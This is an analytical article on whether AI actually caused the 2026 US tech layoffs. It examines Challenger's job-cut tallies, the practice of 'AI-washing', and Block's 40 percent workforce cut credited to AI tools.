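# Did AI cause the 2026 US tech layoffs, or was it the stated reason?

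## The 2026 job cuts and five ways AI could explain them

In 2026, technology companies in the United States cut large numbers of jobs while spending record sums on artificial intelligence (AI), and many named AI as a reason for the cuts. Economists, journalists and lawyers disagreed over whether AI had taken over the employees' work, whether companies were cutting payroll to pay for AI, or whether executives were citing AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look better.

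The best-known figures come from a Financial Times analysis published on July 26, 2026. It used company filings and the records of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026), a summary of the analysis, reports that US technology companies had cut close to 140,000 jobs since January, more than a third of all layoffs announced in the country. Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft made nearly 50,000 of those cuts, about 6 percent of their corporate workforce. Those four companies and Alphabet, Google's parent, were expected to spend well over $800 billion on AI during the year.

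Both numbers are approximate. *为AI投资腾资金* (叶, 2026), an account of the same analysis on a Chinese financial news site, lists spending that adds up to slightly less, $795 billion. Of this, $725 billion is capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers) by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and $70 billion is what Oracle planned to invest. Counts of the job losses differ more. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks tech layoffs, had counted 123,305 worldwide by early September, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). That is fewer than the Financial Times had reported in July for the United States alone.

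The wider economy did not obviously explain layoffs on this scale. Hiring had cooled since the post-pandemic boom, but unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in July, and several of the companies making cuts were highly profitable. The summary of "AI-Related Layoffs: Fact Or Fiction?", an article by the US law firm Hall Benefits Law, on Mondaq's *Redundancy/Layoff* page cites Cisco, Amazon and Meta, which announced layoffs while reporting record profits. It raises the question of whether AI is really replacing workers or is a convenient justification for cutting costs to free capital for future technology investments.

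The second half of that question combines two claims. AI is the cause when a company lays people off to buy AI chips, even though no machine does their work, but not when a company lays people off because it hired too many and then cites AI.

### Five explanations

An AI-attributed cut is any announced job cut for which the employer named AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. There are at least five possible explanations for such a cut.

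The simplest explanation is completed replacement, in which AI already does the work the employees did. Suppose an online furniture shop installs a chatbot, and for six months it settles four out of five customer questions without help. The shop then dismisses 40 of its 60 support agents, although customers still ask as many questions as before.

In an anticipatory cut, managers expect AI to do the work later. A bank might dismiss 200 programmers in March because it plans to introduce an AI coding system in the autumn. AI is a real cause of that decision, but the decision depends on a forecast that may turn out wrong. HP came close to this pattern in November 2025, when its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors about an opportunity to "embed AI into HP" that would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts over the coming years. The example comes from Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job,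 or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told the Times that companies were describing AI they expected to introduce. "But it hasn't happened yet," he said, which he considered a reason for skepticism.

Reallocation means cutting jobs to free money or positions for AI projects, chips or data centers. For example, a social network might close its 300-person podcast studio and spend the savings on servers. Neither people nor AI would make the podcasts any more. Pinterest said it would cut about 15 percent of its workforce partly because it was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles". Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, told the Financial Times that "the money has to come from somewhere", referring to Oracle's spending on data centers (quoted in Flanagan, 2026, *Tech’s Layoff Wave Is a Hiring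 Problem Wearing an AI Costume*).

Salary savings can supply only a small part of that money, however. If each of the 50,000 jobs at the four large companies cost $250,000 a year, a round figure chosen for illustration, the cuts would save $12.5 billion a year, less than 2 percent of $795 billion. Reallocation is therefore more plausible as a way to relieve pressure on cash and profits than to fund the whole build-out, especially at a company whose finances are already stretched.

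AI can also cause layoffs through lost demand, when it reduces, or is expected to reduce, what customers spend on a company's product. A firm that sells stock illustrations might lose a third of its revenue as customers switch to image generators, and then dismiss a quarter of its staff, including accountants and salespeople whose own tasks AI has not affected. *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times in August, reports that many of the 2026 layoffs were at software companies whose share prices had fallen in an AI-driven sell-off. Sales figures would be needed to show that these companies had lost customers, because a fall in share price shows only that investors are worried.

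The last possibility is relabeling, or AI-washing, in which a company attributes job cuts to AI when it made them for other reasons, such as overhiring or weak results. For example, a food-delivery company that doubled its staff during the pandemic and then stopped growing might dismiss 500 people in 2026 and announce that it is becoming an "AI-first" business. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this is common. He told the Financial Times that technology executives typically say AI makes them more efficient "rather than admit that they overhired". Fortune reported that Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, suspects companies also use AI to explain away thinner margins and lower revenue, when the real problem is that they have coped badly with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

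Companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs made for other reasons. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who studies AI and work, told the Times that attributing layoffs to AI lets an executive appear to have adopted the technology and found savings. She called this a "very investor-friendly message", far more so than admitting that the business is ailing, although share prices have often failed to rise after these announcements. The motive does not prove that any given company relabeled its layoffs, and some companies have reasons to play AI down. Microsoft said that its adoption of AI was not the deciding factor in its layoffs. 叶 attributed such statements, from Microsoft and others, to a wish to avoid a bad reaction in the market. If an employer cuts jobs because of AI but describes the cut as a reorganization, it is not counted as AI-attributed.

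### What would have happened without AI

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the same cut would have happened, at the same size and at the same time, without AI. Only a relabeled cut would have, so AI is a cause of the other four kinds. AI does the dismissed employees' former work in only one of those four, completed replacement.

People who disagree about the 2026 layoffs are often answering different questions. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that "these firms are automating a lot of work". His claim is about AI replacing workers, and it could be true even if firms dismissed thousands of people to pay for data centers. Those dismissals would all count as caused by AI under the counterfactual test.

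In a hypothetical example, a software company cuts 100 jobs and announces that AI is changing the way it operates. Thirty of the jobs were in offices it would have closed that month anyway. It cut another 50 to pay for chips. Software now does the remaining 20 jobs.

| What "AI caused it" means | Jobs | Which jobs count |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does the work | 20 | Those whose work software has taken over |
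| The jobs would have survived without AI | 70 | The 20 above and the 50 that paid for chips |
| The employer named AI as a reason | 100 | The whole announcement |

AI replaced 20 of the 100 dismissed workers, so a headline that it replaced all 100 overstates the replacement fivefold. Another 50 would have kept their jobs if the company had not wanted chips, so saying that AI accounts for only 20 of the dismissals is also wrong. The charge of AI-washing is accurate for the remaining 30.

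The count depends on timing. If the company had planned to close those offices a year later, but closed them early because it wanted the cash for chips, then the 30 employees each lost a year of work because of AI. They would have lost their jobs within several years anyway, but not by the date of the announcement, so the test has to specify when the cut happened as well as how large it was.

Companies seldom fit only one of these explanations, because a single dismissal can have several causes. The Times listed missed financial targets, overhiring, tariffs and the loss of a big client among the ordinary causes, and any of these can combine with AI. In July 2026 Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs, most of them in its Xbox gaming business, three years after it had bought the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $75 billion. Jaluria said of the technology companies that "they are moving from one bet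 to the next". Microsoft might have tolerated a disappointing games business if it had not also been paying for data centers, and it might have paid for the data centers without cutting jobs in a games business that was doing well. If both are true, removing either pressure would have saved the jobs, so each is a full cause and nobody can assign 60 percent of the blame to one and 40 percent to the other.

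"Without AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one company goes without AI tools and projects while the rest of the world stays the same, or that the AI boom never happened, which would change a great deal else. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of machines for making advanced chips, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 after a year in which its sales rose 16 percent. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, described its earnings as fueled by AI, while the company's finance chief explained the cuts as a way to remove inefficient layers. Without the boom, ASML would have sold fewer machines and might have cut more jobs, and Microsoft might have moved on to some other expensive project. The first reading is easier to apply to a particular layoff.

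Even then, nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI. An investigator has to infer it from other evidence, such as the plans managers made beforehand, whether the work continued after the employees left, who or what then did it, and where the savings went. Layoff announcements rarely contain much of this evidence.

### AI-washing, from products to layoffs

The term AI-washing is older than the layoffs and originally referred to exaggerated claims about using AI rather than job cuts. In July 2017 the technology research firm Gartner (2017) complained that vendors were "AI washing" by applying the AI label indiscriminately to their products. More than 1,000 vendors then called themselves AI companies or said they used AI. Gartner modeled the term on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products or practices are. In March 2024 the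 US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed its first civil penalties for this kind of AI-washing, on two investment advisers that had made misleading statements about their use of AI.

Forrester, another research firm, was applying the term to layoffs by the autumn of 2025. Its *Predictions 2026* mentioned AI-washing in a forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. A later Forrester report, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, which the Times dated to January 2026, defined AI-washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", often at companies with no AI application ready to fill the roles.

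That definition leaves the term's boundary unclear, since a cut can be financially motivated and still rest on a sincere expectation about AI. Zillman took the term to cover two practices: citing AI vaguely to justify layoffs made for other reasons, and laying people off too early in the hope of efficiency gains. The first is relabeling and the second is an anticipatory cut. An executive who dismisses people too early has made a bad forecast but has not necessarily misled anyone about the reason. If the AI system arrives late and works, an anticipatory cut becomes a replacement after the fact, but a relabeled cut does not.

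Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the expression to a wider audience in February 2026. In an interview with CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit, he said there was some AI washing, in which people were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". This is the counterfactual test in everyday words. Altman added that AI was also displacing some jobs, and did not claim to know the proportion of each. Fortune reported that he also expected new kinds of work to appear, but thought the effect of AI doing jobs would "begin to be palpable" within the next few years.

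Altman's concession is somewhat credible because OpenAI sells AI and has little to gain by telling customers that some of the technology's reported effects on staffing are fictitious. The company may benefit with the public, though, which is less likely to blame it for layoffs that would have happened anyway. The remark doesn't show how many of the year's cuts belong in each group.

In May Altman went further, telling a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that AI would not bring a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". The same week Chris Olah, a co-founder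 of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Altman still expected disruption, though, and by the end of October *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI* (Landymore, 2026) was reporting his view that AI's disruption of the job market was a good thing.

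## How a job cut comes to be counted as caused by AI

Most of the quoted figures for AI-attributed job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which sorts each month's announced cuts by industry, state and reason. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a trade news site. They record the reason the employer gives. The tally therefore does not independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions.

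### Announced cuts and actual departures

Challenger counts the job cuts that employers say they plan to make. An announced cut can mean dismissing current staff, closing unfilled positions or dropping an earlier plan to hire, according to notes on the Challenger report by CME Group, a futures exchange operator. The cut may take effect at once, later, or never if circumstances change. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) notes that some of the employees leave by accepting early retirement. When an employer spreads its cuts over several years, Challenger records the figure in the announcement.

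Suppose a manufacturer announces in November 2026 that it will cut 5,000 jobs by 2030. All 5,000 go into the November count. If 2,000 of the affected employees then retire and the company cancels another 1,000 cuts, it will have dismissed 2,000 people, some of them years after the announcement.

In November 2026, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to *Challenger Report*, Challenger's own summary of the month (Blumenfeld, 2026). Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. The plan probably accounts for much of both November 2026 totals, although few of the affected employees can have left yet.

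### One reason for each job

The *August 2026 Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) divides the year's 529,914 job cuts to date among 26 reasons, from bankruptcy to a cattle shortage. The categories add up exactly to the total, so each job is counted under only one. If an employer cuts a job because it has lost a big client and also expects AI to take over some of the work, the table cannot show both causes.

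The categories also overlap. "Restructuring", with 73,649 cuts by August, describes what a company is doing rather than why. Cuts by an employer that reorganizes around AI without mentioning it could easily be counted there. In July employers gave restructuring as the reason for 2,815 cuts and AI for 10,970. In August they gave restructuring for 16,173 and AI for 3,462. The table doesn't show whether companies had different motives in August or just described them differently.

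Two cases from July show how Challenger handles vague mentions of AI. The payments company Visa said it was cutting 7 percent of its jobs to become more efficient, and that AI would change how its people worked. Challenger put those cuts in its AI category. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses, who check whether treatment is necessary, after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, a description hospital leaders called "misleading". Datavant advertises its AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using. Challenger therefore filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cuts in which the employer names new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger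 Report* (2026).

The rule is reasonable for a firm that has only public statements to work with. But it counted Visa's cuts as AI-related, though they were based on what AI was expected to do, and left out the nurses' jobs, where software may already have been doing the work. The AI category also includes cuts made to reallocate money. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of April's figures that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (quoted in CME Group, 2026).

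The category for technological change matters more for comparisons between years. In the first half of 2025, employers explicitly attributed only 75 cuts to AI, while about 20,000 were listed under technological updates. Andy Challenger told HR Dive he suspected that some of those were AI cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) lists 20,219 cuts for the year through August in the technological category, which then covered both automation and possible AI, and 10,375 cuts explicitly attributed to AI. By August 2026 the firm had split the technological category in two, and for January to August of that year it listed 1,353 cuts under automation and 12, all Montefiore nurses, under "possibly AI".

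So some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts may be a change in wording. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160 percent from 54,694 a year earlier, according to figures cited in International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Even if all 20,219 technological cuts were added to the 2025 figure, the rise would still be about 90 percent. That assumption is extreme, since some of those cuts surely involved ordinary automation.

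Andy Challenger said in the July report that companies had gone "from hedging to aggressively citing" AI as a reason for job cuts, although naming it can put off current and prospective employees. He expected companies to become more careful again as regulation took shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track.

### The monthly figures

AI was the most common stated reason for job cuts in every month from March to July 2026. Employers gave it for 15,341 cuts in March, according to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High*, and for 38,579 in May, according to CME Group (2026). It fell to fourth place in August. Market and economic conditions came first in September, according to 李's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, a Chinese news report.

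In the table below, the row for January and February, the AI figure for September, and the tech figure for October come from subtracting the published months from Challenger's running totals.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed, all industries | AI share | Tech cuts, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% | 33,330 |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
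| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | 10,799 |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | 5,576 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 178,450 |

Job cuts attributed to AI totaled 101,743 by the end of June. August, September and October together added about 8,700, less than a quarter of the number added in May. November added more than 16 times as many as October.

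These swings are what one would expect if the timing of a few large employers' announcements determines each month's total. They do not track the usefulness of AI systems, which did not fall between May and October or grow 16-fold in November. The monthly totals were just as uneven in 2025. Employers attributed 31,309 cuts to AI that October, according to CME Group, and 142 in December, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). October accounted for 57 percent of the year's AI-attributed cuts.

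A single month's figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is taking over work. The figures of 40 percent for May and 3 percent for October are both accurate, so a writer could make AI look like the main cause of layoffs or a negligible one by choosing the month. The 11-month share of 21 percent is a better guide to how often employers blame AI, though a large multi-year plan can distort that too.

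November's rebound also came from different companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that AI "was back in a big way". The companies citing it now included insurers and makers of consumer products, and he said they were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), another Chinese report, gives Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate as examples. Of the five explanations, these plans are closer to anticipatory cuts than to completed replacement.

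### How many tech cuts were AI-attributed?

The two large totals in the table measure different things. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November for any reason, while employers in all industries attributed 142,393 cuts to AI. The two columns were almost equal in May, but this was a coincidence, and they count different sets of jobs.

Challenger reports job cuts by industry and by reason, but not by the two combined, so its reports don't give the number of tech cuts that employers attributed to AI. The monthly figures do set an upper limit. In November, employers in all industries attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, while tech companies announced 6,949 cuts for any reason. At least 14,043 of the AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, therefore came from other industries. The same subtraction gives at least 337 AI-attributed cuts outside tech in May and at least 1,103 in July. Subtracting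 all three figures from the total of 142,393 AI-attributed cuts leaves at most 126,910 in tech. Tech companies therefore attributed at most 71 percent of their cuts to AI and gave some other reason for at least 51,540.

The totals alone don't set a useful minimum for how many tech job cuts were attributed to AI, but Andy Challenger said in the July report that AI-related cutting "has been limited outside of the Tech sector". His firm had recorded only one such cut in health care, of 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider. If "limited" means that tech companies made at least two-thirds of the 112,713 AI-attributed cuts announced by the end of July, which is a guess, then they blamed AI for at least half of the sector's 149,023 cuts.

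The website TradingPlatforms found a similar proportion worldwide. It counted 163,427 tech layoffs by early August, and companies had cited AI as a factor in 91,215 of them, or 56 percent, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026). Unlike Challenger's tally, this one covers other countries and includes layoffs where AI was only one of several factors. Together, the two tallies suggest that AI was the stated reason for somewhat more than half of US tech cuts in the first seven months of the year. The share for the whole period to November is probably lower, because tech companies kept cutting jobs in the autumn, when few employers of any kind cited AI.

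### Why other trackers have different totals

TradingPlatforms' worldwide figure is only about 10 percent higher than the one Challenger gave for US-based employers at the end of July. Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count of 123,305 in early September is about 32,000 lower than Challenger's tech total through August. A worldwide count should be larger than a US count, so the trackers must be counting different things.

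The counts define the tech industry differently. TradingPlatforms includes 22,633 layoffs at e-commerce companies and online marketplaces. Challenger treats financial technology, telecommunications and electronics as separate industries, and financial technology companies alone had announced 15,034 cuts by the end of November. The counts also cover different kinds of events. Challenger includes multi-year plans and early retirements, which a tracker of completed layoffs would leave out or add later.

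Large employers widen these differences. TradingPlatforms counts 25,254 layoffs at Oracle since January, or 15 percent of the tracker's worldwide total. They came in several rounds and in countries including India, Canada and Mexico. A tracker that missed one of those rounds, or counted only American employees, would report a noticeably lower total for the industry.

### Tech's share and the comparison with 2025

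The Financial Times reported close to 140,000 tech cuts, which fits Challenger's first-half count of 139,156. It also said that tech made up more than a third of all announced cuts, which is slightly too high on Challenger's figures. Employers announced 443,604 cuts in those six months, so tech's share was 31.4 percent, which Challenger called "nearly a third". Leaving out government jobs raises the share to 32.7 percent. The newspaper also used company filings and may have had a different total in mind. By November tech's share had fallen to 26 percent.

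Tech cuts through November were 16 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, while cuts in the economy as a whole were 41 percent lower. Tech was less exceptional than this contrast suggests, because government cuts made the 2025 total unusually high. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, accounted for 293,753 announced cuts that year among federal employees and contractors. Without the government sector, announced cuts through August fell 15 percent instead of 41.

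Challenger's November summary gives no equivalent figure, but one can be estimated. Government cuts fell 92 percent to 23,794, which implies roughly 300,000 a year earlier. Excluding government from both years, job cuts fell about 23 percent. Excluding tech as well, they fell about 31 percent, while cuts at tech companies rose.

The size of tech's increase in announced job cuts depends heavily on when the count ends. The sector's year-to-date total was 83 percent above the previous year's at the end of June, 52 percent above by August and 16 percent above by November. From August through November 2026, tech companies announced 29,427 cuts, fewer than half the 64,285 they announced in the same months of 2025. In October 2025 alone they announced 33,281, six times as many as in October 2026.

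## Block: a 40 percent cut credited to AI tools

Few employers credited AI with a layoff as openly as Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. If Challenger counted the whole reduction as AI-attributed, Block made about a third of the 12,304 such job cuts announced in January and February.

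"A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more," Dorsey wrote. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block wasn't in financial difficulty. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) was $2.87 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 24 percent from a year earlier. When it announced the layoffs, it also raised its 2026 gross profit forecast to $12.2 billion.

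Dorsey explained the timing in a message he also posted on X, reproduced by VentureBeat. He wrote that he could cut jobs gradually "over months or years as this shift plays out" or all at once, and that he chose one large cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust. Gradual cuts would have kept pace with the tools as they improved, so by his own account, at least some of the layoffs were made in anticipation of later improvements.

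Block's share price rose more than 24 percent on news of the cut, according to VentureBeat, and was still up nearly 18 percent during the next day's trading, according to Fortune (2026).

### How Block arrived at 40 percent

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief and chief operating officer, gave the fullest account of what the tools could do. In an interview for Estrada's *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026), she said the cut "was not an overnight decision" and traced it to Goose, an AI agent that Block built to run on top of large language models and had used internally for about 18 months. Goose drafts emails and automates workflows, among other tasks. As an example of the gains, she said that building a model for judging financial risk had previously taken a full quarter, and that a team using the new tools finished one in a fraction of that time.

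Dorsey described a quicker process on a podcast run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm with a partner on Block's board. According to *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026), Dorsey and other executives experimented with AI models over the 2025 year-end holidays and came back convinced that the company had to be smaller. They asked how few people they would need to keep the service running, comply with regulators, and meet their promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in about three weeks.

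The two accounts are compatible, since tools can mature over two years before managers decide quickly what to do about them. But the exercise Dorsey described would not separate work AI could do from work nobody needed. An overstaffed company would find that it needed far fewer people than it employed, even without AI. Dorsey said Block kept some extra people in case it had made mistakes in the calculation, "which we did."

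The evidence Block offered at the time was mostly about programming. Ahuja told Block's earnings call on February 26 that each engineer was shipping over 40 percent more production code (the code that runs its live services) than in September. At face value, a 40 percent gain lets 71 engineers produce what 100 did before, so a company that wanted no extra code could dismiss 29 percent of them. But Block dismissed about 40 percent of its whole workforce, including people who didn't write code, even though it wanted to develop products faster. The cut was therefore larger than the measured gain could justify, which again suggests that managers were counting on further progress. Ahuja also said that some of Block's automation projects were nearly complete while others were at an earlier stage.

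### The overhiring argument

Critics replied that Block had employed too many people. In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, Will Slaughter noted that the company's headcount had more than tripled, from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. The February cut reversed less than half of that increase. Slaughter attributed the cut more to Dorsey's "managerial incompetence" than to AI.

Dorsey replied, "yes we over-hired during covid because i incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. He said Block had corrected this in mid-2024, and that the criticism overlooked the complexity Block had taken on by moving into lending, banking and "buy now, pay later" loans. He added that gross profit per person had stayed at about $500,000 from 2019 until 2024, and that Block was now aiming for more than $2 million.

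Ahuja made the same argument using the same measure. When Estrada asked whether AI was a convenient label for correcting overhiring, Ahuja replied "look at the data" and gave figures for the years between. The table combines her figures with headcounts from Slaughter, Block and The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*.

| Year | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
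|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 3,900 | about $500,000 |
| 2022 | about 12,500 | about $500,000 |
| 2024 | under 12,000 | about $750,000 |
| 2025 | over 10,000 | about $1 million |
| 2026 (target) | under 6,000 | about $2 million |

The figures support Dorsey in one respect. If gross profit per employee stayed level while the headcount tripled, total gross profit must have roughly tripled too, so Block's headcount grew about as fast as its business. That is hard to reconcile with his message to staff in late 2023, in which he wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024).

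The $2 million target is weaker evidence, because most of it follows from the layoffs. The $12.2 billion forecast works out to about $2 million per person with 6,000 employees, compared with $1.2 million with the 10,000 Block had before. Any company that dismissed 40 percent of its staff without lowering its forecast would report a similar increase per person, whether AI had taken over the work or the employees had never been needed.

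The earlier rise from $500,000 to $1 million is not clearly due to AI either. The Decoder reports that Block set a limit of 12,000 employees in November 2023. It then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, according to The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026). Between those cuts, Dorsey reorganized the company by function, such as engineering or sales, instead of by product. At Block's investor presentation in November 2025, an executive called this "functionalization" a key driver of the company's efficiency gains since 2022. Three months later, Dorsey gave AI as the reason for the largest cut. Goose may have helped in 2025, but it came into regular use only in about September 2024, too late to explain much of the improvement in 2024.

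Lending also distorts gross profit per employee. Block records loan losses as an operating expense, not subtracted from gross profit, so more lending raises the measure even if more borrowers default. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the part of the business that includes consumer lending contributed $384 million of the $561 million year-over-year increase in gross profit, or about two-thirds. A larger loan book doesn't need proportionally more staff, with or without AI agents.

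Several people who knew the company well sided with the critics. Futurism's *Block Bloat* quotes Jason Karsh, a former employee, who called the layoffs "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume", and Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, who thought most of the cuts were probably not due to AI. In *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative*, Kowitt (2026) accepted that AI was a factor but argued that the story around it hid management mistakes, including expansion during the pandemic and controversial acquisitions.

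Dorsey's claim to have corrected the overhiring by mid-2024 is also doubtful. He had merged the two structures by then, but Block still employed far more people than it would later keep, and it kept looking for jobs to cut. Before the February announcement, its workforce had already fallen by nearly 3,000 from a peak of about 13,000.

### What happened after the cut

Block's claims about its tools grew stronger over the following months. Block told shareholders in May that by mid-April its engineers were each making more than 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. American Banker's *Jack Dorsey touts Block's AI-driven restructuring* reported that incidents following a code change were over 70 percent less frequent in the first quarter than a year earlier. An internal agent called Builderbot and other AI tools were reviewing more than 90 percent of proposed changes. Pulse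 2.0 quoted Dorsey as writing that in June AI agents "helped write and review nearly all of our production code changes".

In August Dorsey told analysts that the "biggest proof point is our shipping velocity", according to PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results*. His example was Buzz, a platform where employees and AI agents work together. He said a very small team had developed it. He also argued that other businesses could copy the strategy, Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

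The company kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026 its gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier to $3.23 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain costs, rose 92 percent to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with new consumer loans up 40 percent to $19 billion. Losses on loans and other transactions rose faster, by 66 percent. The adjusted figure also excludes a $435 million charge, mostly for legal matters.

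Lending probably contributed less to profit than that. Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, in which the entertainment site Baller Alert recounts Business Insider's reporting. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income was $443 million higher than a year before, so if Block was realizing the full savings by the third quarter, they would account for about half of the increase. The savings would be the same whether AI had taken over the former employees' work or the work was no longer being done.

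On November 4, the day after it published these results, Block cut jobs again. It told employees in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations that it was eliminating their roles, but did not disclose how many. In the internal notice, Block said it was "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that employees could focus on more complex work. The notice did not mention AI, and Block declined to comment.

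The wording describes completed replacement more directly than the February letter did, at least if the tools were already handling those tasks. Under Challenger's rules, the new round would probably count as "possibly AI" rather than as AI-attributed cuts. But rising loan losses and legal costs also gave Block ordinary reasons to save money. The new round also undermined Dorsey's February case for a single cut, in which he warned that repeated rounds would damage trust. Block had said the February restructuring ended in the second quarter.

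### Capable AI or too many employees

A company can grow with 40 percent fewer people because AI has taken over their work, or because many of them had little useful work to do. Block's reported results fit both explanations. Growth can also continue for a while after a harmful cut, because payment fees and loan income come largely from products that employees built earlier. Gross profit was growing at 24 percent just before the layoffs and at 22 percent in the third quarter after them, which mainly shows that the cut did no immediate damage to sales.

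Knowing which teams lost people would help show whether AI was the reason. If it was, the deepest cuts should be in work the tools already did well, such as programming. If Block was removing surplus staff, they should be in duplicated departments and layers of management. The public evidence is limited and mixed. Ahuja told Estrada that there was no company-wide target, and that leaders drew up their own plans around reliable services, regulatory compliance and new products. In his message to staff, Dorsey referred to "smaller and flatter teams", which implies fewer managers. The layoffs also reached people working on AI, according to Fortune (2026).

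Aaron Zamost, a former Block employee who wrote a New York Times essay about the layoffs, argued that AI could not do all of the jobs he had heard the company was eliminating. According to Futurism, he complained that executives were treating AI as equally useful in every discipline. Block's evidence does little to refute this, since its most detailed measurements are about code. The November cuts were in areas where routine work is easier to automate, but they came eight months later.

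Output per engineer is better documented, but an average can rise because the least productive people have left. Suppose 100 engineers make 1,000 code changes a month, or ten each, and the company dismisses 40 who made none. The remaining 60 still make 1,000 changes, so the average rises to about 17 each without anyone working faster.

That effect is too small to explain the figure Block reported, because even in this extreme case the average rises by a factor of 1.67, and Block reported more than 2.5. If Block dismissed 40 percent of its engineers, those who stayed were making at least 50 percent more changes in total than the whole team had made in January. The departures alone could explain the increase only if Block had dismissed at least 60 percent of its engineers and those engineers had been contributing nothing. The departures also can't explain the earlier gain of over 40 percent,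 because Block measured it before the February layoffs.

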